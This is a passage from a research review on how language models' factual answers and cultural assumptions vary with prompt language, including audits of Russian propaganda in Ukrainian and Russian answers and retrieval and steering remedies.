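Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. They collected ten answers per question on ECLeKTic, a benchmark whose facts come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its 12 languages.

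The researchers compared answers across languages by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of the source-language answers, averaged those from the other eleven languages, and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance shrank as they included more answers. For about 90% of questions, it ended up no larger than would be expected between correct answers, and the researchers counted these questions as unbiased.

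This criterion is weak for several reasons. Averaging more answers removes random variation, so the distance would shrink at first even if the model favoured different answers in the two languages, and only the distance that remains is informative. Pooling eleven languages can also hide that the model favours a wrong answer in one of them. The embeddings also partly reflect the script. When the researchers plotted them, the two directions with the most variation often depended heavily on the script, so they plotted the third and fourth instead. If correct answers in different scripts are already far apart, a wrong answer may not stand out.

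The questions that ask for a year are better evidence, because a program can mark them exactly. On these, voting raised accuracy in the target languages enough that the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But there are only about 70 such questions, or 18% of the test, so the margin of error for the source-language score alone is about 12 points, and a substantial gap could go undetected.

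The answers in the two languages also matched more often when the model was confident in its source-language answer. The flattening formula predicts this, but so does a simpler explanation. Models are probably more confident about well-known facts, and these are more likely to appear in text in several languages.

The 95% estimate comes from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on MMLU, with answer options in a mixture of languages. These are general academic questions, and the model can pick the right answer from the options instead of having to recall it. The five languages are English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, which all use the Latin alphabet, so the test doesn't measure the effect of changing alphabets.

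The scoring also makes the share look higher. If a model picks option A six times out of ten in the original version, but picks A four times and B five times in the mixed version, its most common answer changes from A to B. Yet the formula counts this as only 0.2 of a biased case, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4.

Some errors that survived voting came from bad translations. For example, the Rock Basement festival had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese, and using the original name fixed the answer.

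### The 12-point gain came from extra translations

The largest improvement in the paper, about 12 points, came from a different method, which adds up to five translations of the question to the prompt and takes a single answer. In the table, "both right" is ECLeKTic's overall score, and the gap is accuracy in the source language minus accuracy in the target languages.

| Model | Both right, question alone (%) | Both right, five translations added (%) | Gap, question alone | Gap, five translations added |
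|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

Piratla and colleagues see this as another way to reduce random variation. But each translation also supplies another spelling of the key name, which may help the model recognise the subject. The researchers left out translations in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original name, though a spelling in a third script can still help. DeepSeek did slightly better (36.2%) when they had the question translated into English first, which involves no averaging.

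The gains also depended on the languages. On questions from Hebrew and Indonesian sources, asked in those two languages, adding five translations lowered the scores of four of six models. GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. This part of the test is small, but its results don't fit the paper's statement that its findings hold for every combination of larger and smaller languages.

### Voting in Russian

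Diskind and colleagues tested voting more directly. They asked about general facts from Wikidata in 13 languages, including Russian. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Method | English | Russian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 66.5 | 50.2 | 16.3 |
| One answer after reasoning in the question's language | 72.6 | 58.1 | 14.5 |
| Majority of 13 answers in the question's language | 70.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 |
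| Majority of 13 answers, with the model choosing a language to reason in | 77.7 | 73.6 | 4.1 |

Voting in the same language narrowed the 16-point gap between English and Russian by only about two points. If the model's most common answers were the same in both languages, and it just gave them less consistently in Russian, 13 votes should have brought the scores much closer. Letting the model change languages helped far more, which suggests that the language of the question or the reasoning affects which answer the model gives most often.

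At least one of the 13 same-language answers was right for 72.3% of the questions in Russian, 78.3% in Ukrainian and 84.0% in English. On about 17% of the Russian questions, the right answer appeared but lost the vote. For most of these, adding more answers to the vote would probably still produce the wrong one.

Repetition worked better on ECLeKTic, where combining 13 same-language answers raised average accuracy from 38.4% for one direct answer to 50.6%, although the combining method could also select a less common answer. Variation between answers therefore seems to matter more for these obscure facts than for the general ones, but the 90% estimate is probably too high for other questions.

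### Unfamiliar names can cause either error

Unstable answers could explain the advantage of a shared script described in the previous section, because a name in an unfamiliar alphabet may make the model less likely to produce the right answer. If the model doesn't recognise the name at all, it may instead consistently give a plausible wrong answer, which would be a biased error.

Piratla and colleagues also found that names were the main difficulty. When they put the original names into the translated ECLeKTic questions, the gap shrank by 60 to 70% for Gemini 2.0 models. In the earlier experiment with downloadable reasoning models, supplying the original name closed only about a quarter of the gap between scripts. The two experiments used different models and methods, and an original name also reveals the source language, which is a useful hint.

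A model doesn't always need to have seen a name written in the question's alphabet to answer correctly. One Hindi question is about which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. The researchers found that place name online only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models answered the question correctly in almost every language. Across the test, the number of languages in which a name appears online poorly predicted the number in which models answered correctly.

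To connect the two explanations, researchers would have to compare repeated answers separately for languages that share a script and languages that don't. The paper's closest comparison groups languages by how much text they have, which puts Indonesian, written in Latin script, in the same group as Hebrew, which is not.

### Facts that don't reach the answer

Even within one language, a model can fail to produce a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could do so for 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts.

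These failures can reflect either missing knowledge or unstable answers. A fact counted as known only if the model answered correctly more than half the time on each of four versions of the question. A model that was right on 45% of tries would fail, and so would one that always gave the same wrong answer.

Working in several languages adds steps at which a model can fail to produce a fact it has learned. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises studies of models' internal workings that point to two such steps. The model may fail to convert the question into a form that its languages share, or it may find the answer in that form but fail to put it into the right words.

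In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) looked for information that is present inside a model but missing from its answer. They gave eight downloadable models 1,500 claims in eight languages, including Russian, and compared how strongly each model favoured the word TRUE over FALSE. Half the claims were false, such as "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria".

They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier for separating true claims from false ones using only the model's internal activity. They scored both the probe and the model's own verdicts by AUROC, the probability that a random true claim ranks above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For Llama 3B in Arabic, the verdicts scored 0.523 and the probe 0.871. The model's activity therefore contained information about which claims were true, but its verdicts reflected almost none of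 it.

The probe also beat the verdicts in English, by 0.066 on average, so only the extra shortfall in other languages points to a language problem. The average verdict score was 0.046 lower outside English. Of this, 0.026 came from weaker information inside the model and 0.021 from extra loss before the verdict. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The balance varied greatly between models, as subtracting the published averages shows:

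| Model | Gap with English | Weaker internal information | Extra loss before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.117 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Llama 70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |

A uniform loss of confidence can't explain these gaps, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the claims in the same order and so wouldn't change AUROC.

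Ahmad and colleagues then tried to recover the lost information with a correction called RoSh. It rotates and shifts a model's internal activity for claims in another language to align with its activity for the same claims in English, at up to three layers of the network. RoSh is reversible, so it can't add or remove information about a claim. It closed 75% of the gap on average. Llama 3B's score rose from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic and from 0.787 to 0.838 in Russian, compared with 0.857 in English. When the researchers matched claims with the wrong English counterparts, scores fell well below those of the uncorrected models, so the improvement depended on the match in meaning. RoSh had little room to raise Llama 70B's score in Russian, which was already 0.872, compared with 0.879 in English.

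The claims are a narrow sample of knowledge. Almost three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages, and a probe trained on 750 of them could learn which pairs of places sound plausible without detecting individual facts. The translations come from templates that don't adjust word endings, so the Polish version of the claim about Croatia is ungrammatical, and many Russian claims probably are too. These errors may have lowered the scores. Judging whether a claim is true is also easier than recalling a name.

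### Rejecting false statements

Some errors in judging statements are clearly biased. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things it connects. They had five models judge the statements in eight languages, which did not include Russian or Ukrainian. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Statements | English | German | Korean |
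|---|---|---|---|
| True, and accepted | 80.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| False with a random subject, and rejected | 69.5 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
| False with a plausible subject, and rejected | 76.4 | 55.6 | 29.4 |

The model rejected only about a quarter of the false Korean statements, when random guessing would reject half, though a test with only true statements would make Korean look like its best language. Lower confidence could bring its success rate down towards 50% but not below it, so its most likely answer must have changed for many statements. A majority vote would reject even fewer false statements. If each had a 25% chance of rejection on every try, a vote over nine tries would reject only about 5% of them.

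The model's tendency to answer "true" is only part of the problem. In English, it answered "true" to 80% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones with a random subject, a difference of 50 points. In Korean, the figures were 88% and 75%, a difference of only 13 points, so the model was also much worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

Qwen3 14B had the opposite tendency and accepted only 21.6% of the true Korean statements, compared with 58.0% in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results varied much less across languages, but it had also written the test sentences, which may have helped it. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese, so its results may not apply to languages it does support.

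Park and colleagues doubt that the script is the main cause, because Llama did about equally badly in Korean and Japanese, which have different writing systems. But neither language uses the Latin alphabet, so this comparison can't rule out that Llama does worse in non-Latin scripts generally.

These biases are a problem for any method that treats consistent answers as reliable. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) describes a method that asks a model the same cultural question repeatedly in English and the local language, then uses an answer from the language with the more consistent replies to train the model in the other. Choosing the more consistent language makes sense if the errors are unbiased, but if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer in one language, the method could teach it to give that answer in the other.

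## When the prompt language changes which culture the model assumes

If asked "Who was the first president?", a model might answer Leonid Kravchuk in Ukrainian, Boris Yeltsin in Russian, and George Washington in English. Each answer is right for some country, and the model may be able to give all three in any of these languages when the question names the country. This question doesn't, so the language is often the only clue to which country the user means.

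The hetman question has one right answer in every language because it names Ukraine and 1918. If a test question leaves out the country, as those in CulturALL often do, a change in which country the model assumes can look like a loss of knowledge.

### How well language works as a clue

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but it answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can learn a local fact and still not give it when the prompt's language is the only clue to the country.

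Researchers gave seven models questions with two options, such as whether an American name or a local one is more likely "here". They asked the questions in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with or without a sentence saying which country the user lives in. The models usually did at least 10 points better in English with the country stated than in the local language without it. The average gap was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

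This comparison changes both the language and the information about the user, so a model that reads Bengali poorly would show a gap even if it guessed the country correctly. But the gap shrank greatly when Veselovsky and colleagues added one local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, to the question in the local language. The models could evidently read the questions well enough and mainly needed a stronger hint about the place.

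Other indirect clues are unreliable too. In one example from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), Gemini 3.1 described the quantity of eggs in a picture differently when the user wrote "I am from China", but not when only a name and a style of music suggested that the user was Chinese. When the user's country was Brazil, the indirect clues changed the description and the direct statement changed it back.

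In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested which country a model assumes when a question doesn't name one. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, and asked 32 models in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of the responses included the American answer. The expected figure was 26% rather than zero, because some countries share an answer with the United States (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21).

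In 17.5% of responses, the models gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which does a Korean user little harm. They replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5%. Training models to follow instructions made them list more answers, and the excess of American answers grew at nearly the same rate as the lists.

Languages that several countries share are a bigger problem. In Spanish, the answers fitted Mexico, Spain and Argentina more often than their share of the test would predict, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. Countries with more speakers generally did better. Mor-Lan and colleagues did not include Russian, but the same pattern would favour Yeltsin over Kravchuk for the many people in Ukraine who ask in Russian. The models that named Russia too often as the origin of dishes when asked in Russian made a different kind of mistake, because a dish's origin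 does not depend on who is asking.

### Advice and everyday customs

Language also affects answers to questions that don't seem to be about any country. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice about subjects such as sleep, savings and job interviews, basing them on real conversations with ChatGPT. They put each request to five small or medium-sized open models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten replies from each model in each language, 6,000 in all.

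Jain and Chopra used a language model to judge replies in different languages, and it rated those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than the others. English replies translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi replies translated into English, so the judge was not simply marking down Hindi. Jain and Chopra then translated all the replies into English and asked the judge which of six cultures each one reflected, and it usually picked the culture associated with the original language.

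The judge could not answer "none", however, so it gave even a neutral workout plan a cultural label. Its instructions also listed signs to look for, such as collectivism or respect for hierarchy, which invites stereotyping. At least one of the requests is not neutral, because it gives a house price in "lacks", a misspelling of *lakhs*, an Indian unit of 100,000.

The two findings also have different implications for users. Someone who asks in Hindi how to invest retirement savings may well want advice that fits India, but wouldn't want worse advice.

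In a second experiment, Jain and Chopra tested Qwen3-14B in the same six languages on more than 750 questions about 29 regions, taken from CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts. Accuracy differed between languages by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00000001). Adding random strings of characters to the questions had no comparable effect (p = 0.80), so changing the prompt does not by itself explain the differences.

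Jain and Chopra see this as further evidence that models associate culture with language. But CulturalBench questions generally name the place they are about, so the model can answer without inferring the user's location. Weaker proficiency in a language or poor translation could produce the same differences, and random strings don't test for either.

### The same question in eight languages

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) used GPT-5.2 to remove the country from questions in BLEnD, the test of everyday life that Ying and colleagues also used. For example, "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" Each question had four answer options, which BLEnD links to particular countries. The test set had 391 items built from 79 questions, in English,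 Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.

The table shows how often three open models chose the same option in different languages. Answers in two languages would match by chance about 25% of the time. For the last column, the researchers told the model to answer as a person from each of eight countries and averaged the results.

| Model | Any two languages agree (%) | All eight agree (%) | All eight agree, nationality stated (%) |
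|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.2 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |

When the prompt doesn't state a nationality, these questions have no single right answer, so disagreement between languages isn't necessarily an error. Disagreement is an error once the prompt states a nationality. If that nationality is Mexican, for example, the answer about the most popular sport should be the same in Spanish and Greek. Yet stating the nationality hardly made the models more consistent, and they chose the answer linked to the stated country only 42 to 58% of the time.

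Resck and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the models favouring the culture associated with the prompt language. To test this, they checked which answer each model favoured at every layer of the network. In the later layers, the models increasingly favoured the country associated with the language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. Over the whole network, the preference for a country grew more when the prompt was in that country's own language than when it was in the other languages, by 4.4 percentage points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 1.9 for Qwen.

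Models seem to lean towards a country's culture when prompted in its language, but this lean is probably too small to explain most of the disagreement between languages, even though many items had no option from the country concerned. Answers in any two languages differed on 31 to 52% of the items. Qwen's answers differed most between languages but leaned least towards the local culture, and we would expect the opposite if the lean were the main cause.

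Weak language skills and unstable answers are more likely causes for a model as small as Qwen. Its answers agreed more often between pairs of languages among English, Chinese and Spanish (59.5%) than between pairs among the five languages with less text (45.5%). Translation may also have contributed. A check of 240 samples found discrepancies, mostly minor, in about 7% of the translated options. If these were spread at random, 44% of the items would have a discrepancy in at least one of the eight languages.

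Prompt language can matter even when the question names the place. Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026), in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, asked nine recent models 717 questions about Bengali culture in Bangla and English. In English, the models more often replaced a local answer with a more widely known one. Giving them a passage that contained the answer reduced the problem but did not remove it, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause.

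Their main published example, a question about the name of a handmade towel from the village of Jugihati, is less convincing. The correct answer is "Buti gamcha", but GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihati gamcha" in both languages, so the error looks like an ordinary gap in knowledge rather than an effect of asking in English.

### Same facts, different framing

On politically disputed subjects, changing the prompt language can change the facts in an answer or only how it presents them. Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha in 2022, and an answer that calls the killings staged is wrong in any language. Whether Ukrainian campaign groups have too much influence over elected politicians is a matter of judgement, and two answers can give the same facts but lead the reader to opposite views.

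Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, found a difference of the second kind by asking ChatGPT 5.2, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, to analyze the same English document. It was the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups listed "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky.

Both replies described the same kinds of signatories and the same domestic and foreign audiences. The Russian reply called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose supervision "substitutes for the people's mandate", which resembles how Russian state media describe such groups. The Ukrainian reply called them a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" that restrains those in power "from below".

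The contrast is striking, but it comes from one document and one conversation in each language. Two conversations in Russian might also have differed. In each conversation, Smirnov first asked the model to translate the document, so the model already had a Russian or Ukrainian version in the conversation when it began the analysis. The wording of that translation could have influenced the analysis.

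### Four versions of one model

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three versions that other developers had adapted to Ukrainian or Russian. They chose ten disputes that feature in Russian propaganda, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation and whether the government in Kyiv is a "Nazi regime". Each model had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian one, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. These are the average shares for the factual position when a detailed, analytical prompt was in Russian:

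| Model | Adapted for | Factual position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | (original) | 70 |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5 |
| Saiga | Russian | 78 |

Kamińska and Klynina call it a paradox that the Ukrainian model did worst and the Russian one best. But MamayLM, which is also for Ukrainian users, did almost as well as Saiga. The results show that adapting a model to Ukrainian doesn't guarantee that it will reject Russian propaganda, particularly when someone asks in Russian.

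They also conclude that Russian prompts moved Lapa away from the factual position and Saiga towards it, but they measured each model against the average of all four, so a change in one model affects the results of the others. Over the ten disputes, Lapa's total difference from the average went from −95 points in English to −185 in Russian, while Saiga's went from +55 to +90.

Suppose only Lapa's answers changed, and it scored 12 points lower per dispute in Russian. The average of the four models would fall by 3 points, so Lapa's total would drop by 90 and Saiga's would rise by 30, which is nearly all of Saiga's actual 35-point rise. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that Russian prompts made Lapa worse relative to the others, but weak evidence that they made Saiga better.

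The largest difference was in framing. On the "Nazi regime" question in Russian, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both answers included Ukraine's democratic institutions and the poor election results of its far right. Saiga's answer presented the opposing arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate counterarguments.

The percentages a model gives do not always match what it wrote. In Russian, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that position only 35%. With a shorter, conversational prompt, it gave 75%.

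Models sometimes favour Russia even when asked in English, so a pro-Russian answer to a question in Russian doesn't prove that the language caused it. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon asked 27 open models 2,803 multiple-choice questions in English. The models chose the option that reflected Russian propaganda on 26.9% of the questions about history. A comparison between languages needs a baseline like this for each model.

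### Training and deliberate policy

Kamińska and Klynina ran downloadable models without operator instructions, so the differences they found must come from training. A commercial assistant also has instructions and filters that the company can change at any time.

Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, tested six assistants in English, Ukrainian and Russian on seven facts about the war in Ukraine. He reports in a Kyiv Independent opinion article (*I tested Russia's AI*) that Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the English questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers but in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were 86 to 95% accurate and never endorsed propaganda, though some gave evasive answers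 about who had provoked the war.

Each language had seven questions, so 86% is six answers and 29% is two. The result for Alice is too lopsided to be chance, but DeepSeek's could easily change with different questions. DeepSeek's figure also includes both false claims and loaded terms, such as "coup" for the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14.

Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha, then replacing this answer with a refusal seconds later. This is good evidence that the model could produce the right answer and that a filter in Yandex's system removed it. The recording doesn't show whether Alice's false answers in Russian come from the company's instructions, its choice of training examples or ordinary Russian web text. For DeepSeek, Russian web text alone could explain the result.

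The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a much smaller effect of language when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in 2025. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, 18% of the responses contained traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to sources that spread them. The results varied widely by topic but very little by prompt language. This fits Samokhodskyi's finding that the Western assistants avoided propaganda in all three languages. The test did not include Alice, which had the largest difference between languages.

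Some companies limit how far answers may vary. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* allows answers to change in language or tone for a particular country, but not in "the substance or balance of facts". OpenAI also promises to tell users when the law requires it to leave something out. Smirnov's two analyses would be a borderline case under the first rule, because they gave the same facts with a different balance.

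### When answers should differ

The arguments for consistency and for local variation mostly concern different questions. Jain and Chopra want users to get equally good answers in every language. Resck and colleagues want the same answer in every language when the user's nationality is known, but think adapting to the language is often appropriate when the nationality is unknown. Mor-Lan and colleagues also want answers that fit the user's country, but warn that the language alone often doesn't identify that country.

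| Question | Should stay the same | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Who was hetman of Ukraine in 1918? | The person | The spelling of the name |
| Did Russian forces kill civilians in Bucha? | The answer and the evidence | The amount of background |
| Which day in May marks the end of the Second World War? | The date for each country | The country the model assumes |
| How should I invest my savings? | The quality of the advice | Taxes, currency and products |
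| Do campaign groups have too much influence in Ukraine? | The facts and the range of views | The examples and background |

Consistency is not enough even for questions in the first two rows, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. For questions in the third row, a consistent answer may be worse than one that varies by language. Ukraine marks the end of the Second World War on 8 May and Russia on 9 May, so a model that always answers "9 May" misleads people in Ukraine.

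Adapting to the language would help Ukrainian speakers with this question but not Ukrainians who ask in Russian. A model can avoid misleading them by naming the country its answer applies to or by giving both dates. If the user has mentioned living in Kharkiv, the answer should be 8 May in either language.

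## Methods for reducing the gap

*Retrieval* can supply a fact that a model never learned, which changing the prompt language cannot do. A program searches a collection of texts for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. Retrieval can also help when a model learned the fact but fails to recall it in the language of the question.

### Giving a model local text

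Libovický and colleagues tried retrieval on the CUS-QA development questions. They split the Wikipedia in each country's language into chunks of 512 tokens and converted each chunk into an embedding. For each question, they gave the model the three chunks whose embeddings were closest to the question's. The table shows the percentage of answers about Ukraine that the judge accepted.

| Model | Ukrainian, closed-book | Ukrainian, with Wikipedia | English, closed-book | English, with Wikipedia |
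|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 44.2 | 34.8 | 33.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | 46.0 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 19.2 |

Retrieval roughly doubled the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral in Ukrainian but barely changed their scores in English. Llama 3.1 8B went from scoring 11 points lower in Ukrainian than in English to scoring 11 points higher.

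Libovický and colleagues read the English outputs and found that the models had often answered in Ukrainian despite the instructions. The English scores therefore probably understate how often a model found the right passage, although an answer in Ukrainian is of little use to someone who can't read the language.

Questions about Slovakia didn't have this problem. With text retrieved from Slovak Wikipedia, Llama 3.3's score rose from 47.1% to 73.4% in English and from 43.8% to 76.9% in Slovak, so a model can use a document in one language to answer in another. Libovický and colleagues think the search worked better there because Slovak Wikipedia is smaller and its articles are shorter. All the Ukrainian answers came from Ukrainian Wikipedia, so Llama 3.3's score of 58.7% suggests that the search often missed the right passage.

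Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, removed the search step by giving models the right passage. They collected facts that appear in the opening section of a Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia article but not in the opening of its Mandarin or German counterpart, then asked about them in Mandarin or German. These are the results for Qwen2.5 72B:

| Text added to the question | Cantonese facts (%) | Bavarian facts (%) |
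|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17 |
| Opening of the Mandarin or German article | 21 | 20 |
| Opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article | 88 | 81 |

The model could read the local text well enough, even in Bavarian, which has little text online. Translating the Cantonese text into Mandarin first barely changed its accuracy (86%). For facts recorded only in Ukrainian, searching Ukrainian sources should therefore help more than searching Russian or English ones.

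Finding the right Ukrainian passage is harder. In *JGU Mainz's Submission to the WMT25 Shared Task*, Saadi, Bui and colleagues (2025) combined retrieval with extra training for a small model and scored 35.8% on Ukrainian exam questions, compared with 31.2% for the contest's baseline. They attribute the modest gain partly to poor embeddings, which they say result from models splitting Cyrillic words into too many pieces. However, they took the embeddings from the small model that answered the questions, not from one built for search.

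Trokhymovych, Oliinyk and Nyzhnyk (2026), in *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment*, got better results when their search combined embeddings with keywords. They reduced each keyword to its dictionary form because Ukrainian nouns change endings. The right page was among the top three results for 92% of practice questions, but these covered only 41 documents, and searching all of Ukrainian Wikipedia would be much harder.

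### When the sources disagree

A search can also return documents that contradict each other. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked the same question in both languages. The facts were newer than the models' training text, so the models had to rely on the articles.

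When only the non-English article contained the fact, the five larger models did about equally well in both languages. The three models with eight billion parameters were 12 to 18 points less accurate in English.

The researchers then had a language model change a name, date or number in the English article. All the models then tended to answer from the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 56 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The pattern remained when the researchers altered the non-English article instead.

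A chatbot that finds conflicting Ukrainian and Russian pages might give the Ukrainian account to someone who asks in Ukrainian and the Russian account to someone who asks in Russian. Every language pair Ki and colleagues tested included English, so they did not test this one.

In the three small models, switching off eight attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, narrowed a gap of about 60 points by only 5. Training the models to give the original answer in both languages left a gap of less than 2 points.

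In this training, the original answer always came from the non-English article. A model could learn to always use that article's answer, so it would answer the same way in both languages but be wrong whenever the article is wrong. Ki and colleagues think a model that can't resolve a conflict should tell the user about it, but neither method teaches this.

### Further training on Ukrainian text

Developers can also change the model itself, which retrieval does not do, by training an existing multilingual model further on text in one language. This may improve both its proficiency in that language and its local knowledge. Lapa and MamayLM, the two Ukrainian models in the propaganda audit, are examples. According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT made MamayLM by training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a large filtered collection of text and merging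 different versions of the model.

INSAIT's *Announcing MamayLM, an efficient state-of-the-art Ukrainian LLM* reports that the first version of MamayLM did better on Ukraine's national school exams than any model of similar size and than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. It also led models of its size on general tests in Ukrainian and English. INSAIT says version 1.0 also led models of its size in both languages. Version 2.0 added a 27-billion-parameter model.

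These results suggest that further training in Ukrainian doesn't have to make a model worse in English. They don't show whether the language gap on cultural questions changed, because the exams are in Ukrainian and include grammar as well as history and literature. A comparison with other developers' models also can't separate the effect of the further training from the strengths of the original model.

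*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) has a more suitable design. It pairs Lapa with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model it is based on, and a small MamayLM with a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Both models in a pair run with identical settings, so any difference should come from the adaptation. Giving the same pairs the CUS-QA questions in Ukrainian and English would show whether adaptation adds local knowledge and whether the model can use it in English.

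Further training can also have unwanted effects or fail to help. In the propaganda audit, Lapa supported the factual position less than the original Gemma did when asked in Russian. MamayLM 2.0 at first had trouble replying in Ukrainian, according to dev.ua's *The developers of MamayLM, an AI model for the Ukrainian language*, though INSAIT has since fixed the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only the Greek and Polish adapted models had better access to local facts than general models did.

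### Choosing the language to reason in

If a model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it in the language of the question, reasoning in another language may help. Diskind and colleagues found that it helped with ECLeKTic's local facts, as described earlier, and with general facts in 13 languages. On the general facts, reasoning in the question's language raised accuracy by 7 points over answering directly, and reasoning in English raised it by 12. The gain was 16 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language.

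Choosing a language took about as much computing as reasoning in the question's language, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the larger gain. Agreement between answers in different languages also rose by more than the increase in accuracy alone would produce. The improvement appeared in all six models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B.

English is therefore a reasonable default, but often not the best choice. *Language Specific Knowledge* (Agarwal et al., 2025), cited by Diskind and colleagues, found that models answer some questions, especially culture-specific ones, better when they reason in a language other than English.

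This method needs only an instruction in the prompt. It works best for questions that name the country. If a question doesn't, reasoning in Ukrainian could lead the model to assume the user means Ukraine. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote raises accuracy further, but 13 answers cost roughly 13 times as much as one.

### Steering a model towards a local answer

Some questions, such as the nationality of a public figure with two passports, have several defensible answers. A model may tend to give one answer in English and another in Bulgarian, although it has learned both. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B give the same answers to such questions in English as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish.

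The study compared three kinds of intervention:

- A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the country concerned.
- *Activation steering* changes the model's internal activity while it answers. Manev compared the activity for answers the model prefers in English with the activity for answers it prefers in, say, Bulgarian, then added the difference at one layer of the network.
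- *Preference training* shows the model two answers to the same prompt and adjusts a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, to make one more likely relative to the other.

Manev sampled answers repeatedly and measured how much the English answers differed from those in the other language, on a scale from 0 (the same answers in the same proportions) to 1 (no answers in common). The table gives the results for the version of the test with the clearest effects.

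| Language to match | Unchanged | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
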